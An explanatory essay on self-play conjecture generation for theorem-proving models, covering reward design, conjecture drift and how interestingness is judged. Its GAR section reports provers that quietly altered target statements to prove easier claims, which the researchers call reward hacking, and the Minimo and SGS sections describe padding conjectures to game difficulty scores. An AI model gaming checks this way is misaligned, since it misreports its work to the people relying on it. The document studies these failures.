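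However, the score depends on the graph, and an endless supply of trivial variations can form a well-connected one. One such family starts with *n* = *n* and repeatedly adds a zero to the left side, before or after what is already there. The first step gives *n* + 0 = *n* and 0 + *n* = *n*, the second gives four longer statements, and the twentieth gives more than a million. Each statement has two longer neighbours and, except at the start, one shorter neighbour, so the graph is a tree that meets the connectivity condition. Adjacent statements should also be about equally hard for a prover that can remove zeros. The theorem would then imply exponential growth, and the number of theorems within reach would grow too, although the prover would be learning almost nothing.

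### How plausible the assumptions are

It is reasonable to assume that the system starts with some theorems and proofs, because human-written libraries provide them. It is also reasonable to expect a prover to do well on new theorems from the same source as its training data, at least for a while. But exponential growth cannot continue forever in a language model of fixed size, because the model can read statements only up to a certain length, and there are finitely many of those.

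The assumptions about neighbours are harder to satisfy. Every point in the graph is a theorem, so the conjecturer never proposes anything false, whereas real conjecturers often do. Neighbours must also be about equally hard for every prover in the class. Two theorems therefore can't be neighbours if any model in the class has memorised a proof of one but cannot prove the other. With a broad class of language models, this could remove most of the edges, but the growth theorem needs many. A narrower class would keep more edges but might exclude the prover that training produces.

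Chen and Li give an example of a graph that could satisfy the assumptions about neighbours. It uses a finite number system in which the powers of one element, *g*, run through every element and then return to the start. Each theorem states that some power of *g* equals a given element, and its neighbours are the theorems about the next higher and lower powers. These theorems form a cycle, which does not meet the connectivity condition because it is finite. An infinite version would be a chain, which does not meet the condition either.

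Chen and Li acknowledge that graphs made of poorly connected clusters violate the condition. Mathematics may well form such a graph, since a technique for proving inequalities often gives little help with topology. But the graph's structure depends on which provers and edges one chooses, so general observations about mathematics cannot settle whether it is poorly connected.

Measured results cannot easily settle the question either. Bailey and colleagues fitted their results to a curve that levels off, but they were counting how many of 3,323 fixed targets their prover had solved, and that number cannot grow exponentially for long. Progress on the targets could level off while the number of other theorems the system can prove keeps rising.

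## Which conjectures the systems come to favour

What a prover learns depends on which statements its conjecturer has learned to write. Published examples from Minimo and STP show some of these statements, and GAR's experiments show what can happen when a prover changes the statement it was given.

### Minimo: longer statements, not deeper ones

Minimo's group theory has three symbols besides equality: an operation, an identity element *e* and an inverse. Its four axioms make the operation associative and commutative, make *eg* equal *g* for every *g*, and make *g*⁻¹*g* equal *e*. Poesia and colleagues report that early conjectures included *e* = *e*. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that, for every *g* in the group,

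if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))).

The proof took nine steps, but the statement has almost no content. Its conclusion is the assumption with four extra copies of *e*. Multiplying by *e* changes nothing, so the conclusion simplifies to *e* = (*g*⁻¹)².

A much shorter statement can take more thought to prove. To show that the inverse of *g*⁻¹ is *g*, one multiplies (*g*⁻¹)⁻¹ by *e* and rewrites *e* as *gg*⁻¹, so the expression gets longer before it gets shorter.

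Proofs grew longer in all three of Minimo's domains. For the group theory conjectures labelled "hard", the average rose from 3.67 steps to 6.10.

Minimo's difficulty score helps explain this growth. The score depends on the product of the probabilities of a proof's steps, so every extra step makes a statement look harder. If each step has a probability of 0.6, a three-step proof has a likelihood of about 0.22 and a nine-step proof about 0.01. A three-step proof with two steps at 0.6 would score as hard as the nine-step proof only if its third step had a probability of about 1 in 36. The conjecturer can therefore get the "hard" label by adding routine steps, without finding a statement whose proof needs an unlikely idea.

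Minimo also has no way to store a theorem and use it as a lemma, so proofs of deep results become very long. Suppose the first result in a chain takes one step, and each later result applies the previous one to two different expressions and adds one step. With stored lemmas, each later proof takes three steps, so ten of them take 30. Without them, each proof has to repeat the earlier ones in full, and the tenth later proof takes 2,047 steps. Minimo's search stops after examining 1,000 new situations, so it could not get past the eighth later proof.

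Definitions would shorten the statements themselves. Minimo has no symbol for powers, so *g*¹⁶ takes 16 copies of *g* and 15 of the operation. If it could define squaring, it could write *g*¹⁶ in five symbols by squaring *g* four times. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) points out that earlier systems that construct their own problems do not create new definitions.

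Adding unnecessary assumptions can also make a statement new without making it harder. When Poesia and colleagues switched off learning from failed searches, the conjectures became easy. The arithmetic conjecturer kept adding new combinations of assumptions that the proof did not need, and its most common conclusion was often 0 = 0. A typical statement would be "If *n* + 0 = *s*(*m*), then 0 = 0".

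The scoring rule may not be the only cause of the longer statements. Minimo also trains its conjecturer on facts it derives during failed searches, and these can be long after a series of rewriting steps. A run that scored the average probability per step, instead of the product, would help separate the two explanations.

### Three examples from STP

STP starts from human-written theorems, so its conjectures look more like ordinary mathematics. Dong and Ma published three of them from the last round of the Lean run to show their quality.

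One seed theorem states that 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² when *x* is between 0 and 1. The conjecturer wrote that, for the same *x* and every whole number *n* ≥ 1,

(1 + *x*)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + *x*ⁿ.

This turns one inequality into an infinite family. The proof expands the power and drops terms that cannot be negative, as the seed's proof does. But the inequalities are looser than they need to be. When *x* = 1 and *n* = 10, the left side is 1,048,576 and the right side is 2. The simpler inequality (1 + *x*)ⁿ ≥ 1 + *x*ⁿ is also true, and gives the seed when *n* = 2.

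Another seed states that *n* − 1 divides *n*ᵏ − 1. For example, 3 divides 4³ − 1, which is 63. The conjecturer restated this with remainders:

(*x*ⁿ − 1) mod (*x* − 1) ≤ 1 for *n* > 1,

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. The seed already implies that the remainder is 0 whenever *x* is at least 2, so the bound of 1 is true but not tight. Dong and Ma call the conjecture somewhat unusual and doubt that any dataset would include it. They suggest that it may still help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

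The last seed gives the sum of an infinite series, in which √5/4 is multiplied by 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, for a total of √5/3. The conjecturer replaced √5/4 with a variable *a*:

*a* + *a*/4 + *a*/16 + … = *a*/(1 − 1/4) for 0 < *a* ≤ 1.

This generalises the seed, which is the case *a* = √5/4. The restriction on *a* is unnecessary because the formula holds for every real number.

Dong and Ma picked these three by hand from millions of conjectures, so they show what the conjecturer could produce but not what it usually produced. A less impressive example, published to illustrate the format of the model's output, is the two-part conjecture about positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with sum 1. One part reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4. The other states that 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* is at least 3/4, although this sum of reciprocals is always at least 9.

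### STP's drift toward algebra

In early experiments, Dong and Ma found that after several rounds of self-play, most conjectures were about algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. They attribute this partly to LeanWorkbook's large share of inequalities. This is a case of conjecturer collapse, in which the conjecturer drifts toward narrow or artificial statements that earn reward but do little to improve the prover.

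A small advantage can grow quickly when a model trains on its own selected output. Suppose 60% of the conjectures are about algebra and 40% about number theory, and the algebra ones are twice as likely to have a pass rate in the range STP selects. The selected set is then 75% algebra. If the conjecturer reproduces that mix in the next round, and does the same in later rounds, the share of algebra in the selected set rises to 86%, 92% and then 96%. This happens even though a selected algebra conjecture counts no more than a selected number theory conjecture. Seeds from other subjects would slow the drift, but they did not prevent it in the early experiments.

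Dong and Ma point out that rewarding conjectures only individually can lead the conjecturer to produce a single kind, making the whole set too narrow even if each conjecture is suitable practice. They added three corrections.

### Requiring the lemma

The first correction is the rule that a conjecture's proof must use the lemma in its prompt. If the lemma is a fact about prime divisors, an unrelated inequality gets no reward, even if its difficulty is suitable. The more specific the lemma is to the seed's subject, the more closely the rule ties the conjecture to that subject. The fact that squares are never negative, for example, is useful for proving so many inequalities that requiring it rules out little.

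### The elegance filter

The next correction removes statements that are long compared with their proofs. For each remaining conjecture, the system computes

length of the shortest correct proof ÷ length of the statement,

and drops the lowest 20%. If a statement is 200 characters long and its shortest proof is 60, the ratio is 0.3. If a statement of 40 characters needs a proof of 120, the ratio is 3. Dong and Ma use the filter to discourage artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals.

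STP's filter works best on padding that the proof doesn't use. Adding an assumption to 0 = 0 lengthens the statement but not the proof, so the ratio of proof length to statement length falls. In Minimo, removing each extra copy of *e* takes a step, so the proof grows along with the statement. Lean has commands that can remove many such copies at once, so this kind of padding would often lower the ratio in STP too.

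The cutoff is relative, so the filter drops about a fifth of the conjectures in every round. If half of them were badly padded, most of those would stay, and if none were, the filter would still remove some good ones. It could also remove a worthwhile theorem that one of Lean's automatic commands can prove in a single line.

### Reweighting toward human statements

The third correction reweights the remaining conjectures for training so that their mix of subjects resembles that of the unproved human-written statements. The system measures the similarity of two statements by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the current model computes from the text. Dong and Ma expect statements with similar proof techniques to have similar embeddings.

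The system matches each unproved statement to the most similar conjecture. With *m* statements and *n* conjectures, it adds 1/*m* to a conjecture's weight for each statement matched to it, then multiplies all the weights by *n* so that they average 1.

Suppose three conjectures remain. A and B are inequalities, and C is about remainders. Four human-written statements are still unproved, with these similarities:

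| Unproved statement | A | B | C | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inequality | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | A |
| A divisibility claim | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | C |
| A claim about primes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |
| A claim about remainders | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | C |

A receives 1/4, B receives 0 and C receives 3/4. Multiplying by three gives final weights of 0.75, 0 and 2.25. Inequalities were two thirds of the conjectures but now have a quarter of the weight, the same as their share of the unproved statements. B drops out of the training data because A is closer to the only unproved inequality.

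A very large weight could make training unstable, so the practical version limits each conjecture's weight. Once the weight passes 3, later statements go to the next most similar conjecture.

This method reproduces the human collection's mix of subjects, including its many inequalities. It also lets LeanWorkbook's unprovable statements influence the weights as much as any others.

People can also give some statements extra influence. The Lean run included practice problems from miniF2F and ProofNet, separate from the test problems. After 24 rounds, Dong and Ma matched each unproved practice problem to 128 conjectures instead of one. About 64,000 LeanWorkbook statements were still unproved at the end of the run. If 250 of the practice problems were too, they would have made up about a third of all matches.

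A version of STP trained without these practice problems solved 57.2% of the miniF2F test with 128 attempts per problem, compared with 61.2% for the full version. On ProofNet the scores were 18.0% and 19.5%. The problems may have helped, but the version without them trained for 24 rounds instead of 48, so the comparison cannot show by how much.

Dong and Ma did not publish separate tests of each correction, so it is unclear which one did the most to prevent the drift. Chen and Li believe that STP's need for an elegance filter and Minimo's longer statements are related problems, both linked to a lack of diversity in the underlying proof ideas. Corrections that work for 48 rounds may fail later, since Bailey and colleagues found that an unguided conjecturer in a longer run came to write mostly long chains of alternatives joined by "or".

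### GAR: provers that change the statement

A prover can also change the statement it was given to prove. Suppose its task is to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every integer *n*. If it replaces 6 with 2 and proves the easier claim, Lean will accept the proof, because it is a correct proof of the statement in the file. The training program has to compare that statement with the original to detect the change.

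Wang and colleagues explain that provers trained to reason at length learn to correct their own mistakes, which can lead them to change the statement as well. Banning such changes completely might suppress useful self-correction, so GAR instead cuts the prover's reward from 1 to 0.5 for a proof that alters the statement, in addition to reducing the conjecturer's reward.

For the run without the penalty, the table tracks the share of statements that the prover altered in at least one of its 16 attempts. With the penalty, this share stayed below 40%.

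| Training step | Statements altered at least once, without the penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9% |
| 1 | 48.2% |
| 2 | 60.4% |
| 3 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 74.1% |

Wang and colleagues call the rise reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

The share of individual proofs with an altered statement could be much lower than these figures. If every attempt were equally and independently likely to alter its statement, a 3.4% chance per attempt would produce the first figure and an 8.1% chance the last. But some statements are probably altered more often than others, so the true rates could be higher. Either way, alteration became more common as training went on.

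The penalty reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. With 32 attempts per miniF2F problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 altered 7.0% of the problems at least once before GAR training and 13.1% after it, even with the penalty. For Goedel-Prover-V2, the share rose from 24.2% to 27.0%. The tests rejected proofs of altered problems, so the alterations did not inflate the scores.

### Where variety and taste come from

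In all three systems, the favoured statements reflect what the scoring rule rewards or fails to penalise. Minimo's score rises with the number of steps, and its statements became longer. STP uses the same range of pass rates for every subject, and its early conjectures narrowed to the most common subject in its data. GAR gives the most direct evidence, because Wang and colleagues removed one part of the reward and measured what changed.

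None of the difficulty rules favours varied or interesting mathematics, so people have to add that preference in other ways. STP takes its subjects from human collections, and Dong and Ma chose the elegance ratio, the 20% cutoff and the extra influence given to certain problems. GAR instructs its model to combine key parts of two existing problems into a new one. For SGS, Bailey and colleagues repeatedly checked generated problems for flaws and revised the judge's instructions so that problems with those flaws would score lower.

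Minimo had the least human guidance and produced some of the emptiest statements, but its small scale may also have contributed. Its network has about 8 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the model in STP's Isabelle runs, and Minimo attempted only 1,000 conjectures per run. A larger system that started from axioms alone might find better statements, especially if it could store lemmas.

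*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that difficulty or novelty is enough. Rewarding a system for reaching new situations works well when it is learning to solve a maze, but in mathematics only some new situations are interesting. Earlier conjecturing programs used rules written by people to pick out the interesting ones. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) describes Graffiti, from the 1980s, which kept only conjectures that did not follow from earlier ones, and HR, from around 2000, which scored its ideas for novelty, surprise, applicability and ease of understanding.

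A system can partly learn to judge which mathematical concepts are interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* introduces EvoAbstract, in which a language model writes programs that rate concepts by how interesting they are. The method keeps the programs that lead to more discoveries, and these did significantly better than fixed, human-written measures in elementary number theory and finite fields. People still shape the results by deciding what counts as a discovery.

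## Steering conjectures toward useful theorems

STP's corrections keep the mix of conjectures close to that of human-written problems, but they don't require any conjecture to help with a particular problem. SGS, the system by Bailey and colleagues, ties each conjecture to one unsolved target problem and has a language model score how well the two fit together.

### One round of SGS

SGS has a conjecturer, a prover and a judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The conjecturer and the prover train throughout the run, while the judge stays frozen. The original model gave a readable score only 54.7% of the time, so before the run the researchers trained the judge on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the rate to over 99%.

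Each round has the following steps:

1. For every target the prover has not yet proved, the conjecturer reads the target and writes one conjecture. Its prompt asks for a lemma or related theorem that is useful for proving the target and simpler than it. The conjecture must not be the same statement with the variables renamed.
2. The prover makes eight attempts at every target and every conjecture, and Lean checks them.
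3. The judge reads each conjecture next to its target and scores it.
4. The prover trains on its accepted proofs, leaving out statements it proved more than half the time.
5. The conjecturer trains on the reward R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is SGS's difficulty reward: 1 minus the pass rate, but zero for unproved conjectures and the easiest 30%. R_guide comes from a written rubric. The judge rates the conjecture's relevance from 0 to 5, where 5 means that proving it would make the target dramatically easier. It rates the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and it gives a redundancy score of 1 if any premise is unnecessary and 0 otherwise. The score is then

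R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

or 0 if this is negative. It is also 0 whenever complexity is 3 or 4, as it is for a conclusion that joins several unrelated claims with "or". The highest possible score is 8.

Suppose the target theorem is that 30 divides *n*⁵ − *n* for every whole number *n*. The table shows how four conjectures might score, assuming the last one is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

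| Conjecture | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | R_guide | Proofs in 8 attempts | R_solve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 divides *n*⁵ − *n* | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| If *n* > 7, then 2 and 5 both divide *n*⁵ − *n* | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.875 | 4.38 |
| 5 divides *n*⁵ − *n*, or *n*² = 2, or *n* + 1 is prime, or *n* < 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 2 divides *n*⁵ − *n* | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

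The system then rescales the rewards so that the lowest in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1. If these four conjectures were the whole batch, their rewards would be 1, 0.83, 0 and 0. With R_solve alone, the second and third conjectures would have tied for the highest reward, and the first would have ranked below them.

Because the system multiplies the two scores, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. But the rubric adds its component scores, so an irrelevant statement can outscore a relevant one. A trivial statement unrelated to the target still gets 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 if its conclusion is simple and it has no unnecessary premises. A statement from the right subfield with a moderately complex conclusion and a redundant premise gets only 2. A renamed copy of the target can also get 3 from the judge, but the prover has failed on the target so far and will probably fail on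 the copy too, which would make R_solve zero.

### The main experiment

Bailey and colleagues chose the 3,323 targets using two existing provers and GPT-5 mini. They removed statements that were easy for the provers and any whose negation either prover could prove. The main run lasted about 200 rounds.

For comparison, they trained the same model on the targets alone with three kinds of reinforcement learning and kept the best as a baseline. Within 4 million attempts, the baseline proved all but 1,346 of the targets, or 59.5% of them. To estimate where each method would level off, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

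*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

*C* is the number of generated outputs, *R*₀ is the share at the start, *C*ₘ is the value of *C* at which the curve is halfway up, and *B* controls how steeply it rises. As *C* grows, the share approaches *A*, the fitted ceiling. SGS passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own ceiling was 7% higher. It also overtook STP on the same targets after about 1 million outputs.

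After 8 million generated outputs, SGS had proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never proved. The baseline scores zero on this set by definition, and it ran for only half as long. A second baseline run would probably have proved some of these targets. All these figures also count problems that the systems trained on, so they measure how many chosen problems SGS can eventually prove rather than how well its prover handles new ones.

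Bailey and colleagues looked for signs that the conjectures act as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets that SGS proved, they tracked how often each target's conjecture was suitable for training the prover. This frequency rose as the proof approached. Helpful conjectures would produce that pattern, but the average R_solve rose over the whole run, so the pattern could have appeared even for targets that the conjectures did not help.

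The paper's abstract emphasises that the 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which has about 96 times as many parameters. The larger model had four attempts at each target, about 13,300 in total, and no training on these problems. SGS passed it after generating 6.3 million outputs, or about 1,900 per target. Even if each of the larger model's attempts used 96 times as much compute, its four attempts would use only as much as 384 by the smaller one. The comparison shows that long training can make up for a small model's initial weakness, but not which model would prove more with equal compute.

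### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of SGS matter, the researchers ran versions without some of them.

| Version | Conjecturer sees a target | Conjecturer trains | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | yes | yes | yes | fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No judge | yes | yes | no | fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | worse than both, better than the baseline |
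| No target | no | yes | no | no better than the baseline |

Showing the conjecturer a target made the most difference. Without one, it was prompted to write a meaningful theorem from a random area of mathematics, with R_solve as its only reward. It learned to write many conjectures of suitable difficulty, but training on them did not help the prover with the targets. This is direct evidence that suitable difficulty is not enough to make conjectures useful. STP beat expert iteration without showing its conjecturer any unsolved problems, but its seed theorems and reweighting also tied its conjectures to a human collection.

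Without the judge, the share of conjectures with "or" in their conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The likely reason is that adding alternatives with "or" can't make a true statement false but gives the prover more ways to go wrong, so it is a safe way to get a low but positive pass rate. Full SGS kept writing statements about as short as the targets. For one target about the sides of a triangle, it wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is one of the cases a proof by cases would need.

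The judge's effect on the number of targets proved is much less certain. Without the judge, the prover had more provable conjectures to train on and still proved fewer targets, but the fitted ceilings differ by only 1.6 points, or about 53 problems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve on random halves of its data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. If both ceilings are that uncertain, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Refitting one run also leaves out the variation between runs. SGS was ahead throughout training, but the counts are cumulative, so an early lead carries forward. The judge may matter more in longer runs, because the version without it began to produce large numbers of provable "or" statements only after about 4 million generated outputs.

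The frozen conjecturer failed differently. It kept generating the same kinds of statements while the prover improved, so fewer and fewer of its conjectures were hard enough to train on. Eventually the prover was training on little besides the targets, as in the baseline.

The way the prover trains can also leave the conjecturer without reward. When the researchers trained the prover with CISPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same problem, its attempts became almost identical. It then proved a statement either nearly every time or never, which usually gives an R_solve of zero. The conjecturer stopped learning, and SGS did no better than CISPO alone.

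### AlphaProof's variants

AlphaProof also generates practice problems related to a hard target, but the model that writes them never trains on the results. Hubert and colleagues prompt Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, with examples from a set of 791 pairs, each containing a Lean problem and a variant of it. The examples show standard ways to approach a problem, such as simplifying it, generalising it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. A separate program makes small, systematic changes to the target's assumptions and conclusion.

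Lean discards malformed variants. The system then gives the most promising ones back to Gemini as starting points, for up to 15 rounds. A variant can count as promising because its text closely resembles the target's, which is a much cruder test of relevance than SGS's judge. Each target gets hundreds of thousands of variants.

A copy of the trained prover then practises on the target and its variants. It tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a false variant can also supply training data. A scheduler favours statements the prover has solved in some but not all recent attempts. Practice ends when the prover proves the target. The scheduler uses pass rates much as a difficulty reward does, but to choose among existing variants rather than to change how Gemini writes new ones.

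The table compares this method with a longer search by the original prover. One benchmark has 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, and the other has 189 Putnam problems. A TPU is an AI chip made by Google.

| Method | Compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
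| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 1,000 times as much compute as the 12-hour search, so the variants may not account for all of the gain. Multiplying the search time by 360, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If each doubling of search time kept adding the same number of points, 500 TPU days of search would solve about 56% of the IMO problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, not far below the results with variants. The gains from search may well shrink long before that, and Hubert and colleagues write that training on variants often solves problems that more search cannot. A search given the same amount of compute would show how much the variants add.

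At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems it attempted by training on variants of each problem for two to three days. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved.

Bailey and colleagues compare their frozen conjecturer to AlphaProof's, but the two differ greatly in scale. SGS writes one conjecture per unsolved target per round, which comes to at most a few hundred per target over the whole run. AlphaProof has hundreds of thousands, written by a far more capable model. So although a frozen conjecturer runs out of useful problems in SGS, one in AlphaProof might last much longer.

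### Rediscovering a textbook

In SGS and AlphaProof, people name the theorems they want proved. A system that explores without targets needs another way to decide which ideas are worth developing. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* studies this problem in FERMAT, an environment where a program builds a theory from a few starting concepts. The program can use nine rules to make new definitions from old ones and four to make conjectures.

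For example, a program might start with the relation *x* × *z* = *y*. One rule turns this into "there is a *z* such that *x* × *z* = *y*", which means that *x* divides *y*. Another rule counts the numbers that divide *y*. Requiring that count to be 2 defines the primes. But the same rules produce a huge number of pointless definitions, so the program needs a way to rate concepts and build on the best ones.

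EvoAbstract supplies the ratings using functions written by a language model, GPT-4o mini, which is shown the most successful functions so far as examples. At regular intervals, the model also extracts reusable pieces of code from those functions. To test a function, the system uses it to guide a 60-second exploration and counts how many items from a fixed list the exploration finds. The list for number theory has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The list for the other domain, a finite number system with 27 elements, has 67 items.

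The table gives the average number of listed items that each method found. FunSearch is the same evolutionary method without the reusable pieces.

| Rating method | Number theory, from zero and successor | Number theory, from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best fixed measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

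The best fixed measure favours concepts that take few steps to construct. Both evolutionary methods beat it, most clearly when they start from basic arithmetic. EvoAbstract's reusable pieces do not seem to be the reason, because FunSearch did better from two of the three starting points. From the third, EvoAbstract's lead of 1.6 items is small compared with its standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs.

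Starting from basic arithmetic, the system found powers and prime numbers, but it found at most 13% of the list on average. It rarely found the listed conjectures, perhaps because a conjecture has fewer correct formulations than a definition. The best functions also gave equality too high a score, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

The textbook list makes the score objective, but a valuable concept that the textbook leaves out adds nothing to the score, so the score measures only rediscovery. Researchers could use an evolved function to explore beyond the textbook, but they could no longer use the list to check whether the function was working.

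### Whether language models share human judgements

A simpler approach is to ask a language model which problems are interesting. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested how well the models' answers match people's. They asked 12 language models and 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The 18 problems included a deliberately dull one, "What is 28 + 13?"

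The researchers measured agreement by *R*², the share of the variation in one set of average ratings that another set accounts for. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between the models and the people, and was 0.72 between two random halves of the people, so the best models matched the average person about as well as another group of people did. But with so few problems, a single obviously dull one can noticeably raise the agreement.

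Interest and difficulty were more closely correlated in the reasoning models' ratings (*R*² of 0.9 or higher) than in an individual person's (0.47 on average). A reasoning model that scores conjectures for interest may therefore mostly be scoring difficulty, which the pass rate already measures. Most models also gave a much narrower range of ratings than people did, but pooling the ratings of several models brought the spread close to the human one.

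Agreement was much weaker on problems written by language models. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, the researchers removed invalid ones by hand, and 30 new participants rated the rest. They found the problems fairly interesting, with an average rating of about 59 to 63 out of 100 for each model's problems. The model that best predicted these ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with them, which accounts for about 11% of the variation and could be due to chance. A judge in a self-play system reads only model-written statements, so good agreement on human-written problems is weak evidence that it will score those statements well. SGS's judge rates relevance and clarity rather than interest, and would need its own test.

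### Learning from what mathematicians single out

*What makes a theorem interesting?* tests whether features of a theorem and its proof can predict which theorems mathematicians have singled out. The study uses existing choices instead of asking for ratings. Contributors to mathlib mark some theorems as the main results of a file, and other theorems appear on curated lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems, or have their own names. The features include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the number of layers of earlier results the theorem depends on.

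The table compares methods on pairs of theorems from the same subfield, where people singled out only one of the two. It gives the chance that each method ranks that theorem higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| All features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model reading the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
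| All features and language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The first row is essentially the ratio in STP's elegance filter. It predicts people's choices better than chance, but not as well as the features combined. The study also gives counterexamples to the ratio. A routine calculation can have a short statement and a long proof, whereas Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

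A single set of feature weights predicted all three kinds of choice almost as well as separate weights for each. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not help either, so the features can be used to score a theorem as soon as it has a proof. This would suit a self-play system, which already rewards a conjecture only after it has a proof.

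These predictions still may not make a good reward. Somebody thought every theorem in mathlib was worth including, so the comparison is between good theorems and ordinary ones. A conjecturer more often has to choose between a good statement and dull variations on it. In a test of this choice, a language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. Once the study excluded features based on the surrounding text, which tends to lead up to the real theorem, the remaining features identified the original 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage disappeared on kinds of variation missing from the training examples. STP makes this kind of choice constantly, since each of its conjectures is a variation on a seed.

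Definitions were harder to judge in advance. On the same measure, features available at the start identified a file's main definitions with 60.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for later use. People seem to value a definition for the results it makes possible, which do not exist yet when someone first proposes it. The same difficulty affects FERMAT's rating functions, which are used early to select the new definitions to build on.

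### Who decides what is useful

SGS defines usefulness through targets that people choose and a rubric that describes what a helpful conjecture should look like. The targets appear to contribute more, since removing them in experiments erased the whole advantage over the baseline. The rubric is the researchers' best guess, and the judge applies it to two statements without any information about how a proof of the target would go.

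A stricter rubric could require an explanation of how a conjecture would help. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops research conjectures together with partial arguments for or against them. It records what each argument needs, what it establishes and what is still missing. In the earlier example, a useful argument is that a number is divisible by 30 if both 5 and 6 divide it. If the system already has a proof that 6 divides *n*⁵ − *n*, the missing piece is that 5 does too, which is the first conjecture in the table. This makes the conjecture's relevance explicit, and another model can check the argument. MECA also uses language models as critics to reject restatements, direct corollaries and superficial changes to a known result, but their approval is not a formal proof. The system is designed to produce open problems rather than training data.

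A standard learned from data still reflects people's choices. EvoAbstract depends on a textbook, and the weights in *What makes a theorem interesting?* come from the habits of mathematicians. Some of those weights carry over to libraries built by other communities, which suggests they reflect more than one group's conventions.

Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen judge to become inadequate for the hardest problems, because different kinds of conjecture will help as the prover improves. They propose training the judge on the results of self-play, for example by teaching it to give high scores to conjectures whose targets the prover proved soon afterwards. The judge would then learn which conjectures help, although people would still choose the targets. Timing alone is unreliable, however, because the prover might have been about to prove the target anyway. Trial training of the kind SOAR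 uses would better show whether a conjecture helped, but it would take much more compute per conjecture.

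## Whether a curriculum reward values future capability

If researchers trained SGS's judge on what the prover later proves, the conjecturer's reward would depend partly on later results. Most curriculum rewards do not, although their designers sometimes describe them as if they did. To say that such a reward "values future capability" could mean any of four things:

- The designers want a stronger prover.
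- The reward's formula includes the prover's later ability.
- Training favours conjecturers that raise the prover's later ability.
- The conjecturer itself represents the prover's later ability and picks conjectures for its sake.

Each of these can be true even if the ones below it are false. The table gives a verdict for two groups of systems. Minimo, STP, GAR and Absolute Zero use difficulty rewards, while SOAR and *CompassPlay* reward measured or estimated progress.

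| Claim | Difficulty rewards | Progress rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The designers want a stronger prover | true | true |
| The formula includes later ability | false | true, after a short stretch of training |
| Training favours conjecturers that raise later ability | sometimes, as a side effect | partly, one round at a time |
| The conjecturer chooses for the sake of later ability | not shown | not shown |

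SGS falls between the two groups. Its judge estimates how much a conjecture would help with a target, which is a kind of forecast, but the system never compares the forecast with what happens later.

Gaven and colleagues mathematically define the ideal goal selector for MAGELLAN as the one that produces the highest average success rate over all goals at the end of training. Nobody can compute that in advance, so the rule MAGELLAN uses in practice depends only on past progress.

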